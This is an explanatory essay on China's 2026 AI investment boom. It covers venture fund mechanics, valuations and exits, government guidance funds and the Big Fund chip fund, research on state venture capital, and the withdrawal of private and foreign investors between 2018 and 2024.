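# China's 2026 AI investment boom as state industrial policy and as a bubble

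## How venture money is invested and returned, and what a bubble is

China's AI investment boom of 2026 is a surge of money into Chinese companies that make AI models, chips and robots. Governments and state-owned firms supply much of it, alongside private funds, technology companies and stock-market investors. Investors put more into the industry in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, according to *投资人想劝劝AI创业者，理性看待自己的估值吧* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The total would not have passed that of 2025 without a single funding round of more than 50 billion yuan for the model developer DeepSeek. Chinese technology shares fell later in the year.

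Many Chinese investors call the boom a bubble. Leia Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, an August 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, argued that the apparent signs of a bubble are more likely signs of industrial policy. She argued that the funding wastes capital at individual companies but still builds an industry that can compete abroad. Judging that claim requires knowing how venture funds make money, because most of the disputed prices are set in their deals.

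### From commitment to exit

A venture fund pools investors' money for a fixed term. The investors, called limited partners, promise a sum, known as committed capital, and pay it in as the fund manager, or general partner, finds companies to buy into. The manager normally picks the companies, charges a yearly fee of around 2%, and keeps around a fifth of any profit. In China, a limited partner is often a government guidance fund, which the central government or a local one sets up to steer money into chosen industries.

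A fund of 1 billion yuan might make ten investments of 100 million each. Most start-ups disappoint. If six of the ten return nothing and three return only what they cost, the tenth has to return 2.7 billion yuan for the fund to triple its limited partners' money, ignoring fees. This explains much behaviour that otherwise looks reckless, because a manager loses more by missing the one company that grows 27-fold than by overpaying for several that yield no gain.

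A company sells its shares to such funds in rounds, a year or two apart, and each round sets a price for the whole company. Suppose a robot maker has 95 million shares and issues 5 million new ones to our fund at 20 yuan each. The fund pays 100 million yuan and owns 5%. At that price, all 100 million shares come to 2 billion yuan, and newspapers will report that the company "is worth" that much. But the fund has paid only 100 million, and the other 1.9 billion comes from applying its price to the shares it didn't buy.

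Two years later a second investor pays 600 million yuan for 10%, which values the company at 6 billion yuan, or 54 yuan a share. The new shares dilute our fund's stake from 5% to 4.5%, but the fund now records its 5 million shares at 270 million yuan, a gain of 170 million. The fund has received no cash, because the 600 million went to the company, which will spend it on engineers and factories.

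If the next round goes badly and the company raises 200 million yuan at 18 yuan a share, the fund's paper gain becomes a paper loss of 10 million yuan. The company's headline valuation is still 2.2 billion yuan, higher than when the fund first bought, because there are now more shares. A round at a lower share price than the one before is called a down round. NTU TEC's *為什麼估值被砍?*, a guide for founders from a start-up centre at National Taiwan University, describes an early valuation as an advance payment on the future. In a down round, the next investor finds that the evidence for that future has not arrived and offers a lower share price.

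Real valuations can rise faster than in this example. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), a note for the data firm PitchBook, lists a $1 billion investment in the model developer Moonshot AI in February 2024 at a valuation of $2.5 billion, and another of $700 million in January 2026 at $10 billion. The buyers in the later round took 7% of the company, and the price they paid was used to value the other 93%.

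Multiplying the 20 yuan price by every share in the company also overstates a little what the company would fetch, because the venture investor's 20 yuan bought protections along with each share, and founders and employees hold shares without them. 汉坤律师事务所's *汉坤2025年度VC/PE项目数据分析报告* (2026) covers some twenty kinds of term in about 250 Chinese deals that closed in 2025, all advised on by the law firm, known in English as Han Kun. A liquidation preference, for instance, lets the investor take its money out first. If someone bought our robot maker for 500 million yuan, a plain 5% stake would fetch 25 million, but the same stake with a simple preference would recover the full 100 million invested. An anti-dilution right compensates the investor if a later round is priced lower. A redemption clause obliges the company, and often its founder, to buy the stake back with interest if the company misses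 a target such as a listing date.

A fund has to turn its stakes into cash to pay back its limited partners before it expires. The usual term is ten years in the United States, and Wang notes that Chinese funds have shorter terms than Western ones. Meanwhile, companies are taking longer to exit. Tng and George put the median time to exit for Chinese AI companies at five to six years in the late 2010s and nearly ten by 2025. They also count 1,013 venture deals in Chinese AI in 2025 and 22 exits. A company may go through several deals before its one exit, so the two numbers need not match, but a gap that wide means many stakes remain unsold.

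Stock exchange listings account for most of the exit value in their data, but a listing only begins an exit. When the model developer Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, it raised about $559 million at a valuation of about $6.6 billion, so the offering covered less than a tenth of the company. Earlier investors typically have to wait out a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell, and then find buyers at whatever the price is by then.

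The alternatives are a sale of the whole company, a buyback under the redemption clause, or a sale of the stake to another fund. Sales to other funds grew quickly in China once many funds neared their end dates together. *GP主导型S交易专题（三）* (宋, 丁 and colleagues, 2023), also from Han Kun, cites 1,840 such secondary deals in 2021, up almost 70% in a year and worth about 107 billion yuan, and describes a backlog of funds still relying on listings and acquisitions to exit. In one variant, the continuation fund, a manager moves an unsold company out of an expiring fund into a new one that it also runs, so the same firm is on both sides of the sale. PwC's *私募股权中的接续基金* (2026) warns that the transfer price is often at the centre of the lawsuits that follow.

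A fund can exit by selling its stake to another investor in a secondary deal, but the buyer then needs an exit too, so the deal brings no outside money to investors as a group. That money comes only when the company earns it, an industrial buyer pays for the business, or the public buys the shares.

### Beat the drum, pass the flower

Chinese commentators describe a market in which every owner counts on selling to the next one as *ji gu chuan hua*, "beat the drum, pass the flower", after a party game similar to hot potato. Players sit in a circle and pass a flower around while someone beats a drum, and whoever is holding the flower when the drumming stops loses.

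The game is at least as old as *The Dream of the Red Chamber*, a mid-18th-century novel in which a rich family plays it during a lantern festival. Blind musicians hired for the evening do the drumming (Huehns 2022, *Affected by the autumn sounds, stroking the qin strings*). The forfeit is to drink a cup of wine and tell a joke (CliffsNotes, *Summary and Analysis Volume II*).

In finance the forfeit is a loss. Wang has found the phrase in anonymous investor forums and in listed companies' risk disclosures, and lists the markets people have applied it to: the 2015 share bubble, property speculation, the rolling over of local government debt, peer-to-peer lending and, most recently, venture capital. In 2015 people passed on shares, which millions of households had bought as prices rose. ChinaFile reported that a dip of 8.5% over three days that May, small compared with the crash that followed,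 wiped out $1.4 trillion of paper value, or more than $7,000 for the average account holder. In property, people pass on flats they never mean to live in. With local debt, a new lender's money repays the old lender.

Peer-to-peer lending ended the most completely. Online platforms matched savers with borrowers, and some were frauds that could pay savers only while new savers kept joining. Ren, Fang and Liang, in *reflection on P2P from blooming everywhere to completely returning to zero*, cite a regulator's count of about 5,000 platforms at the peak and none by mid-November 2020.

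One Chinese venture capitalist told Wang that investors in the AI market are now hurrying to sell their stakes in overvalued companies before the fundraising stops. This implies that investors know the price is too high and buy anyway, which is a more serious charge than being too optimistic.

Buying an asset known to be worthless can be rational if the buyer may be able to resell it. In *The Bubble Game*, Moinas and Pouget (2013) had people trade such an asset one after another. If a trader can resell at twice the price she paid, she doubles her money unless she is last in line, in which case she loses everything. Buying is therefore profitable on average whenever she puts the chance of being last below one half. If no trader can ever be sure of being last, and prices have no ceiling, everyone can buy without anyone making a mistake. With a ceiling, a trader offered the asset at the highest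 permitted price knows that no later buyer exists, and refuses. The trader before her foresees the refusal and refuses as well, and so on back to the first. Moinas and Pouget ran the experiment with and without a ceiling, and their statistical models suggest that much of the speculation comes from people making some errors in their choices and forming only rough expectations of what others will do. A trader who understands the game perfectly may still buy if she thinks the next trader does not understand it.

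The comparison with the game is imperfect because a start-up, unlike the token, can have real value. NTU TEC's *下一輪誰會接?* describes the same chain of investors as a relay race. As in the game, an early backer cannot get out without a next investor, but the founder is supposed to use each round's money to produce results that make the next investor willing to take over. A chain of rounds is a relay rather than a flower game if the company improves enough between rounds to justify each new price.

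### A boom can be both

In a bubble, prices stay above what likely earnings support because investors expect to sell to a later buyer. Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries, and governments judge it by capacity and technology as well as by profit. A boom can fit both definitions, since one concerns prices and the other concerns the government's aims. For example, a city might invest in a robot maker because it wants a factory. A private fund then pays three times the city's price, expecting that another city will want a factory too. If no second city comes forward and the shares collapse, the city still has its factory, but the private fund has lost most of its money.

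Some people go further and welcome the bubble. *四方激辩* (老孙荐读, 2026), a Chinese survey of the worldwide debate, attributes to Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman the view that a "benign" bubble is a necessary part of a technological revolution, because the frenzy pays for infrastructure and training that outlast it, as happened with the railways and the internet. In the same survey, the investor Ray Dalio takes the opposing view, arguing that wealth existing only as a high valuation can disappear in days, while the debts people took on against it remain.

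Judging how much of the boom is industrial policy and how much is a bubble requires several kinds of evidence, including where the money comes from. Tng and George found government-linked investors in fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, roughly one deal in seven. These counts understate the state's role because a private manager may be investing money from a government that is a limited partner in the fund. But state money does not by itself rule out a bubble. A public investor that must sell its shares within five years depends on finding a buyer at a higher price, as other investors do, while one that wants chip factories and can hold its shares for twenty years does not.

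How buyers arrive at a price is a better test of a bubble. Jiang Haonan, an investor at the venture firm GGV Capital, told 虎嗅网 that some teams now get three to five times the first-round valuation of two or three years ago. The article reports that funds have stopped agonising over technology and business models and care mainly about getting a place in the round. That suggests a bubble, although the higher prices could also reflect better companies. 腾讯科技's *生成式AI，没有第四次泡沫？*, a piece from Tencent's technology news desk about the global AI market in June 2026, describes something closer to the flower game, with everyone aware that prices are climbing and nobody daring to get out first.

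The share prices of listed companies can at least be compared with their profits. *这次AI热潮，如何走向终局？* (券商中国, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the STAR 50, an index of leading shares on Shanghai's technology board, stood at more than 100 times earnings. It cites the economist Jeremy Siegel, who warned days after the American technology boom peaked in March 2000 that no large company had ever gone on to justify a multiple near 100. Siegel's warning was about large companies, however, and a young chip designer with hardly any profit can have an enormous multiple and still be a reasonable purchase. The index's high multiple is therefore a reason for suspicion, but not much more.

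Better tests are possible where enough data exist. *What Drives Stock Prices in a Bubble?* (Chen, Liang and Shi, 2022) studies China's 2015 share bubble using the account records of 18 million Chinese retail investors and of all institutions. Its model divides each price movement among changes in the companies themselves, changes in what investors believed or preferred, and the arrival of new investors. A rise resembles the flower game when it comes mostly from newcomers rather than from better companies. Private funding rounds are much harder to study this way because a start-up's price changes only when a new round closes.

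The remaining evidence comes from what survives after a boom ends. 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026) draws on a database of 914 AI companies from seventy years of booms in several countries. Funding for computer vision companies fell by 67% when their boom ended, and funding for business automation fell by 86% within two years. Yet private investment in AI as a whole never stayed at half its former level for long. Over four decades, other firms absorbed 60% to 80% of the AI companies that failed. Many founders of China's current AI companies came out of the earlier booms in computer vision and self-driving cars.

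A bubble can leave useful things behind without any government having planned it, so surviving factories or engineers are weak evidence for industrial policy unless the state set out to get them and private money would not have paid for them anyway. Their cost and who bore it also matter. A state fund's loss is an expense of the policy that the government may have been willing to pay, whereas a household that bought shares at the top was not trying to advance the policy.

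## Government guidance funds: how they work and what studies found

The Chinese state channels much of its money for young companies through government guidance funds. A three-paragraph central government decree introduced them under that name in 2005 and let national and local authorities set them up to back new ventures. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) dates similar efforts by other governments to at least 1958, when the United States founded its Small Business Investment Company programme.

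For about ten years the Chinese version grew slowly, because local governments found it simpler to subsidize the companies they wanted, often with money borrowed outside the official budget. In August 2014 the national legislature amended the Budget Law to contain local debt, and that December the State Council, China's cabinet, barred local governments from setting their own subsidy rates. Officials still needed economic growth to win promotion, so they looked for a permitted way to pay for it. In 2015 Wuhan's city government announced that money for industrial development should go into equity investments rather than subsidies, and Hunan province announced much the same around then.

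In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), Beraja, Peng and colleagues count an average of 238 new local funds a year between 2013 and 2018. After that the economy slowed, regulators tightened the rules, and the average fell to 115.

Buying shares has some advantages over paying subsidies. A government that owns part of a successful company gets money back, and a fund manager who shares in the profit has a reason to choose companies carefully. Xu Lin, a former senior development official, wrote in 2018 that channeling money through funds was an improvement on the government's old practice of giving it directly to projects and industries.

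When Beijing published its national AI plan in 2017, local governments had already built a system of guidance funds, largely to attract industry to their own areas. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the plan's innovation was to redirect this system towards AI. Chinese AI start-ups received 48% of the world's equity funding for the industry in 2017, up from 11% in 2016, although much of this came from private and foreign investors.

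### Putting a fund together

A city that wants a robot industry might announce a guidance fund of 1 billion yuan, put in 200 million from its budget, and seek the other 800 million from outside investors. Most funds aim to raise 70% to 80% of their money this way, according to *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021). To attract outside investors, the city may forgo interest on its own share or agree to cover their losses.

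Chinese officials call the outside money "social capital", but much of it comes from state-owned companies and state banks. If a state-owned tobacco company puts in the missing 800 million yuan, for example, the city has drawn in no private money. When the National Audit Office examined 235 funds in 16 provinces in 2016, it found that social capital made up only 15% of the money in place. In four provincial funds in Shandong, governments and provincial state-owned companies had supplied about 81% of the money.

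State-owned companies have a reason to agree to invest in guidance funds. A former senior official whom Luong and colleagues quote explains that a state company that loses money in a guidance fund can say it was following government policy. If it loses the same amount in an ordinary private fund, its managers have to answer for the decision. This makes fundraising easier, but some limited partners then have little reason to scrutinize where the money goes.

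Next the city chooses a manager. It can create a management company itself, use a state-owned investment company, or hire a private venture firm. In the 2016 audit, government departments had directly appointed the management companies of 122 of the 235 funds. Many cities have since turned to professional managers, but often keep some control over investment decisions. In a 2019 survey by the research firm Zero2IPO, government finance or state-asset departments had the final say over investments in 29% of funds and held seats on the investment committee in 25%.

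The manager may then invest in companies directly or put the money into other funds, whose managers choose the companies. Beraja and colleagues traced state money through up to four layers of ownership and found that 73% of it went through intermediate funds. This is consistent with KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*, in which a fund professional estimated that only 20% to 30% of state capital used to go straight to start-ups and said that the direct share is now rising. Each layer between the city and the robot maker adds a manager who has to raise money, earn fees and show results.

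The city also has to judge the fund's performance, and Zero2IPO found that government departments usually write the criteria and focus on preserving the value of state assets. This suits venture investing poorly, because officials have to explain each failed start-up as a loss of state money, even if one successful company makes up for all the losses.

Many funds therefore choose safer companies. In 2018 a state financial newspaper reported that about 6% of guidance fund investments went to seed-stage companies, 19% to start-ups, 42% to expanding companies and 31% to mature ones. Cheng and colleagues, using data to the end of 2024, also find that state funds prefer more mature companies than private funds do. Caution does not guarantee good results. A 2019 audit of the city of Dalian's fund found that 11 of the 15 projects backed by its sub-fund had missed expectations and that 8 were in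 court when the fund withdrew.

### Why the money has to come back

A city sets up a fund partly to bring in local wages and taxes, so it usually attaches a local reinvestment requirement, known in Chinese as *fan tou*. If our city requires 1.5 times its contribution of 200 million yuan, 300 million yuan of investment must reach the city. The manager can invest the other 700 million wherever the best companies are.

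Each city that joins leaves less of the fund uncommitted. If three cities each supply 200 million yuan on the same terms, the manager has promised 900 million of the fund's 1 billion yuan before meeting any founders.

Some governments instead require a share of the whole fund to be invested locally. Luong and colleagues cite a consultant who reviewed more than 60 local funds in 2017 and found that many required half of the money to stay local, while some required 40%. The usual figure had been 70% a few years earlier, but governments lowered it because it left managers with too few companies to choose from. Caixin's *Four Things to Know About the State's Role in China's Private Investment* (2020) reported that some local governments still drove away many partners by refusing to pay in until a fund had promised local investments.

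A manager who finds no good robot company in the city can meet the requirement by persuading one from Shenzhen to build a factory there. Jin Yuhang, who founded a venture firm in Sichuan, complained in Caixin's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over* (2024) that he felt he had turned into the "Minister of Investment Promotion". A second factory far from its engineers may be a poor use of the company's money, but the city created the fund to attract such factories. A bubble investor who cared only about resale would not ask for a factory, so these requirements are good evidence of industrial policy. They can still push up prices, because cities competing for the same factory may each accept a high valuation without believing that the company will ever earn enough to justify it.

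Some evidence also supports keeping money local. Private venture funds cluster in rich coastal cities, and some poorer provinces have almost none. Beraja and colleagues find that state funds are spread across the country roughly in line with AI companies, and are most over-represented in poorer provinces. They also find that companies backed by a fund from their own region had produced significantly more software by 2023 than companies backed by a fund from elsewhere, though the two groups had produced similar amounts before the investment. Local managers may know things about nearby founders that do not show up in the data. The same pattern appears among private funds, which have no obligation to invest locally, so it is stronger evidence for the value of local knowledge than for compulsory quotas.

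Officials' short postings make the city's demands more urgent. Wang explains that local officials change departments or move to another place every three to five years, and prefer investments that show progress before their next review. The general manager of a leading guidance fund said in 2019 that technology start-ups need at least five or six years before their results are clear. For example, an official who arrives in 2020 and invests in a start-up in 2021 may have left by 2024, before the start-up's results are clear in 2027. If the official invests in a factory that opens in 2022, there is progress to show in time for the review.

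Officials have little to gain from looking after a predecessor's fund, and may prefer to announce their own. In 2016 Guiyang, the capital of the poor inland province of Guizhou, helped create a big data fund that it expected to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan. Chen Min'er, the provincial leader behind the big data strategy, moved to Chongqing in July 2017. By 2021 the main commercial database still listed no investments by the fund. His departure was probably not the only cause, because Guizhou also had few businesses that needed big data services and few start-ups that offered them.

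Officials also copy each other's choices of industry. Beijing named seven strategic industries in its plan for 2011 to 2015, and a government researcher said it had not expected every province to invest in all seven at once. But local governments thought each added industry would bring more money from the central government. In 2016 an anonymous financial official warned that every province was trying to build a biotech industry and predicted excess capacity within three years. A decade later, *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds* (Zhu, 2026) lists duplicate investment between regions among the reasons for new national rules.

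### How much money there is

Wang's figure for the size of guidance funds, 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) at the end of 2024, comes from Zero2IPO, which added up the registered capital of 2,178 funds. This is committed capital, and some of it may not have been paid in. The total includes 155 public-private partnership funds, which pay for infrastructure. The other 2,023 funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan, against a combined target of 10.39 trillion. The infrastructure funds averaged about 8 billion yuan each, compared with about 3 billion for the others.

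For a long time, guidance funds raised much less than their sponsors' targets. Luong and colleagues report that by early 2020 the funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan against targets of 11 trillion, or 43%. In 2024 the share was 62%. The two counts may not cover exactly the same funds, and part of the increase could come from governments closing funds that never became active. Shenzhen, for instance, closed 19 inactive sub-funds in 2021 and took back the 5.7 billion yuan it had committed to them.

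Even a fully paid-in fund may not have invested in any companies. Suppose a national fund with 10 billion yuan puts 3 billion into a provincial fund, which raises another 5 billion from its province. Before either fund invests in a company, the national fund's 10 billion and the provincial fund's 8 billion add up to 18 billion yuan, but investors have supplied only 15 billion, because the total counts the 3 billion twice.

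In 2018, the National Audit Office checked provincial venture funds and found that one in six had never made an outside investment. Commercial records showed at least one investment by the end of 2021 for only 34% of China's 1,849 guidance funds. The audit covered just 36 funds, but the auditors could see their books. Commercial databases depend largely on what investors disclose, so the true share of active funds in 2021 was probably higher than 34%.

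Money can also leave a fund without reaching the industry it is meant for. Shandong's auditors reported in 2016 that nearly 2 billion yuan of guidance fund capital had gone to uses such as loans and asset management products. In Zhejiang province, the manager of one county's industrial fund used about 91 million yuan to buy shares in companies already trading on an over-the-counter market.

Beraja and colleagues give the most detailed estimate for AI. They attribute $912 billion to 1,863 state funds by mid-2023, but the paper describes this figure once as money invested and once as the funds' total capital. It is safer to read it as the size of the funds, because it equals about 6.4 trillion yuan at seven yuan to the dollar, very close to Zero2IPO's later total for commitments. They trace $184 billion of the funds' investment to 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or 23% of what the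 state funds invested.

The researchers defined AI broadly. They searched companies' registered descriptions for words such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and found 1.4 million AI companies in China. A venture investor today would probably not count some of the 9,623 that received state money as AI companies. This affects the comparison with private funds less, because the same definition applies to both. Private funds had put 21% of their money into AI, so up to 2023 state funds favoured AI only slightly more than private funds did.

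### The Big Fund

The best-known guidance fund is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which the central government set up in 2014 to invest in chips. Its first phase raised 138.7 billion yuan, above its target of 120 billion. The largest shareholders were the Ministry of Finance with about 26%, an arm of the China Development Bank with about 23%, and the national tobacco company with 14%. No private investor took part, so the fund's size is not evidence that investors outside the state expected chips to be profitable.

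The first phase invested in companies along the whole supply chain, including the contract chipmaker SMIC, the memory maker YMTC, and equipment suppliers such as NAURA and Piotech. By 2019 about two-thirds of the investment had gone into manufacturing, which needs the most money and takes the longest to pay back. The fund had put 31.3 billion yuan into 19 listed companies, and it recorded a return of 125% over its first five years. If that return includes unsold shares at market prices, as fund returns normally do, some of it depended on what other investors would then pay for Chinese chip shares.

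A second phase of 204 billion yuan followed in 2019. The third, in 2024, was 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two together. Part of its purpose was to increase production of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Wang notes that the third phase alone is close to the $52.7 billion that the American CHIPS and Science Act provided for semiconductors. The comparison is rough because the American programme pays grants and tax credits, while the Big Fund buys shares that it may later sell at a profit.

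In July 2022 China's anti-corruption authorities announced investigations of Ding Wenwu, the fund's general manager, and Lu Jun, the former head of Sino IC Capital, the company that managed its investments. Corruption is an obvious risk in a fund that gives a few people control over so much money and has only state institutions as limited partners. But the cases do not settle whether the policy worked, because corrupt managers can still finance useful factories.

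Measuring the Big Fund's effect would require knowing how China's chip industry would have developed without it. There is only one Big Fund, and it grew while American export controls were giving Chinese companies a strong reason to buy Chinese chips. Without the fund, SMIC and YMTC might have found other state money, or they might not have survived. Private investors seem unlikely to have financed all of the same investment alone, since none joined the first phase, but how much difference the fund made is unknown.

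Local governments have drawn a more confident lesson from Hefei, whose investment in the memory chip maker CXMT has earned a large return. KrASIA's *Hefei's CXMT jackpot fuels China local governments' tech bets* describes local government financing companies racing to fund makers of drones, rockets and humanoid robots. The consultant Edward Tse told KrASIA that Beijing's praise for the "Hefei model" gave other governments enough reason to try to copy it. A city that considers Hefei's results but not Guiyang's will overestimate its own chances of success.

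### What private managers think of state money

Guidance funds are supposed to work with private fund managers, so it matters whether good managers want the state as an investor. Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023), in *Investing with the Government*, tested this with an experiment at the end of 2019. Together with Zero2IPO, they approached 1,600 fund managers, of whom 688 responded. They asked each manager to rate descriptions of 20 imaginary investors from 1 to 10, assuming that each investor was already interested.

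The researchers assembled each description at random from realistic pieces of text. Two investors might each have a billion yuan, for example, but only one might have ties to a provincial government. Managers had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

On average, ties to the government lowered an investor's rating by 0.114 points, a small effect given that the average rating was about 6.4. The researchers converted this into money by comparing it with the extra points managers gave to large investors, and concluded that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million to avoid a government investor. The conversion is rough because it only distinguishes between investors above and below 1 billion yuan.

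The dislike of investors with government ties came entirely from private managers, and was strongest among those with the best records. In follow-up surveys, managers mostly complained of political interference in their investment decisions. Ties to the central government lowered an investor's rating by about a third of a point, and ties to a province by about a tenth. For local governments, the estimate was slightly positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Local governments can interfere, but they can also speed up permits or cut tax bills. Since they run most guidance funds, the experiment does not show that managers dislike the typical fund.

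The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, with 312 investors rating imaginary fund managers. Managers who already had government investors scored about 0.65 points higher, the largest effect of any characteristic the researchers varied. So a city's money may put off some of the best managers but still help those who accept it raise the rest of the fund.

Because the descriptions were random, the experiment gives good evidence that government ties themselves caused the differences in ratings. It gives weaker evidence about how managers behave, since a manager who rates a state investor 6 instead of 7 may still take its money, particularly if nobody else is offering any.

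The same paper also found that, among real funds, managers with some state ownership reported average annual returns of about 23% between 2015 and 2019, compared with 31% for other managers. The gap remained after adjusting for size and location. This comparison cannot show that state ownership lowers returns, because managers with state ownership may deliberately take on less profitable projects.

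### What happens after the state invests

Beraja and colleagues found more favourable results for the companies that state funds choose. At the time of investment, the average AI company backed by private funds had produced three times as much software as the average company backed by state funds. By the end of 2023, the state-backed companies had increased their output by around 500%, growing faster than the privately backed ones.

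Starting from a small base inflates that rate. A company that goes from 2 software products to 12 has grown by 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 24 has grown by only 300% but added 18 products instead of 10. The privately backed companies did end up with more software in total. The state-backed companies also produced much more than companies with no venture funding, but state funds may have picked companies that were about to grow anyway, and a count of software products is weak evidence that anyone buys them.

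The study's best-known result is that the state invested first in about 71% of the 4,115 AI companies with both state and private investors. Private investors were more likely to follow when a state fund had chosen the company directly than when state money had come through another fund, and the difference was greatest for companies with little software to show. Beraja and colleagues take this to mean that private investors treat the government's choice as information about a company they cannot easily judge.

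When a private fund invests in a company after the state does, the order alone does not prove that the state's investment caused the private one. The private fund might have invested anyway. Even if the state's choice did persuade it, the reason could be that the government had discovered a good company, or that investors expected the company to receive favours because the government had chosen it. Beraja and colleagues accept that political connections could be part of the explanation.

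Cheng and colleagues come closer to showing cause and effect by using the Budget Law of 2014, which constrained every city but had a larger effect on those that had relied heavily on subsidies. State venture investment grew faster in those cities after the law, by about 0.4% for each extra percentage point in a city's earlier subsidy rate. This is what we would expect if the law pushed governments into venture capital. Before the law, the two groups of cities had followed similar paths, once the researchers allowed for other differences between them.

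Private venture investment also rose in the more affected cities, so state money seems to have attracted private money rather than replaced it. Fewer new companies started, but those that did had more capital, and the cities gained more patents and citations. Because the law removed subsidies as well as leading to new venture funds, the drop in new companies may be due to the loss of subsidies, including fewer companies formed mainly to collect them. The results therefore describe a switch from subsidies to venture capital rather than the addition of venture capital alone.

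Zhang (2025) studies the second case, using data on 280 cities over twenty years. He compares cities before and after they first put public money into venture capital with cities that had not done so. Early-stage investment rose in the cities with programmes, as expected, but the number of new companies fell. In *The Hidden Tradeoff in Public Venture Capital*, a summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Zhang reports that more companies started in the industries the government supported and fewer in the others. Entrepreneurs seem to have either moved to the supported industries or given up on starting a company.

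Both studies find that fewer companies start, but they disagree about innovation. Zhang finds fewer invention patents, which examiners check for substance, and more design patents, which they do not. A local government that wants a high patent count to report could welcome either kind. The studies may disagree partly because they use different comparisons, since venture capital could produce better patents than subsidies do but worse ones than no programme at all. Zhang's comparison is also limited because cities decide when to start a programme, and a city may do so just as its economy is changing in other ways. The study controls for economic conditions and competing policies, but it cannot control for everything officials knew when they made that decision.

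State backing also seems to help companies get bank loans. *Government Venture Capital* (2026), a paper from Peking University's HSBC Business School, uses a large Chinese commercial bank's data on companies. Companies with state venture funding borrowed more and invested more in their businesses, while private venture funding had no such association. Some of the benefit also reached their suppliers and customers. Industrial planners would want these effects, but the extra borrowing also means that a bank may share the loss if a state-backed company fails.

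Zhang's 22 interviews with investors, advisers and lawyers help to explain why private funds follow the state. Fund managers in city programmes have legal protection for losses in supported industries but face greater liability for losses elsewhere. Private investors outside the programmes also follow the state, because a company in a favoured industry can expect more state money in later rounds, quicker approvals and an easier stock exchange listing. The later state money and easier listing help early investors sell their stakes, which can make a high price for such a company worth paying.

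## Private investors leave and buyback demands rise, 2018 to 2024

Guidance funds came to dominate Chinese venture capital partly because other investors left. Between 2018 and 2024, new rules cut venture funds off from bank customers' savings, foreign investors pulled back, and the stock exchanges admitted far fewer companies. Investors who could not sell their stakes began demanding that companies and founders buy them back.

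### Why private money shrank

According to Wang, the wealth management industry was the largest source of domestic private money. Banks sold savers products that often lasted only a few months, and some of the money passed through intermediaries into funds that held unlisted companies for years. When one product matured, the bank could repay its buyers with money from the next. In April 2018 regulators prohibited this. A product that bought unlisted shares now had to last at least until the planned date for selling them, and few savers wanted to wait that long.

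Beijing's campaign against internet companies followed in 2021. Regulators fined the e-commerce group Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for anticompetitive behaviour, then turned to Tencent, Meituan and others. The ride-hailing company DiDi listed in New York at the end of June. Within days Chinese regulators opened a cybersecurity investigation and ordered app stores to remove its apps, and a year later the company left the New York exchange. Foreign funds had financed the first internet giants and counted on American listings to get their money out, but DiDi's case showed that a company might have to withdraw even after listing.

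Foreign investors reacted quickly. Caixin's *China Venture Capital Deals Shrink Amid Regulatory Concerns* (2021) reported that deals with foreign participation raised $4.7 billion in July 2021 but only $800 million in the first 25 days of August. One very large round can distort a monthly figure, but the year had been strong until then, with $32.6 billion raised by late August, against $18.9 billion in the first eight months of 2020. Chinese investors also cut back in August 2021, though less sharply.

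American politics also made it harder for investors to exit through American listings. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, passed in 2020, Chinese companies could be removed from American exchanges if American inspectors could not examine their auditors. That risk eased in December 2022, when the American audit regulator said it had gained full access. Wang describes American listings as no longer viable, but Tng and George say the route is narrow but still open. Their example is the self-driving car company WeRide, which listed on Nasdaq in October 2024 at a valuation of $4.3 billion and raised only $120 million.

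In August 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies. The outbound investment rule prohibited some deals and required investors to notify the US government of others. It took effect in January 2025. Wang reports that by then many international firms had split off or reduced their Chinese businesses, or had left China.

Foreign investors began retreating before the order. PitchBook's *Examining US Investments in China* (2023) counts 107 commitments by American limited partners to Chinese funds in 2018 and 31 in 2022. In the first half of 2023, before the order, foreign investors joined 264 deals in Greater China, about 10% of the total and the lowest number on record (PitchBook, 2023).

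The order may well have sped up the retreat. S&P Global (2024) found that American private equity firms invested $650 million in China in the first half of 2024, 88.9% less than a year earlier. The number of deals fell by only 23.7%, so the decline was mostly in large investments. But China's economy was also weak, and a KPMG accountant interviewed by S&P Global cited both the economy and political tensions as reasons for the decline.

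Some of the decline came from high interest rates, which reduced venture investing in most countries, not only in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the number of deals had fallen 42% from its 2021 peak in Asia and 37% worldwide.

### What the figures count

According to Wang, rounds that included foreign investors made up 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture deals in 2018, but only about 20% in 2023. These figures most likely come from a PitchBook series, which *2024 Greater China Private Capital Breakdown* (Gao, 2024) continues to mid-2024. The series counts the full value of every round that a non-Chinese investor joined, so if a foreign fund puts $5 million into a $100 million round, all $100 million counts as foreign participation. Foreign investors may therefore have supplied less than half of the money in 2018.

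The same method explains why the foreign share is much smaller when Gao counts deals instead of dollars. In the first half of 2024, foreign investors took part in 7.3% of deals, but those deals made up 16.9% of total deal value because they were larger than average. Gao's charts also put American investors' share of deal value at 17.2% for that half-year, which is impossible if they are included in the 16.9%. The series is good evidence that foreign participation fell sharply, but its exact percentages are unreliable.

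Other counts show the same trend. The data firm Preqin, in *Greater China VC mega deals driven by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), puts venture funding from foreign investors at $67 billion in 2021 and $19 billion in 2023. Funding from investors within Greater China fell by 17% in 2022 and then recovered slightly to just over $60 billion. By these figures, the foreign share fell from about half to about a quarter in two years. American investors' share of start-up funding fell from over 20% in 2017 and 2018 to under 2% by early 2025, according to figures from the data firm Dealroom cited by China Innovation Watch.

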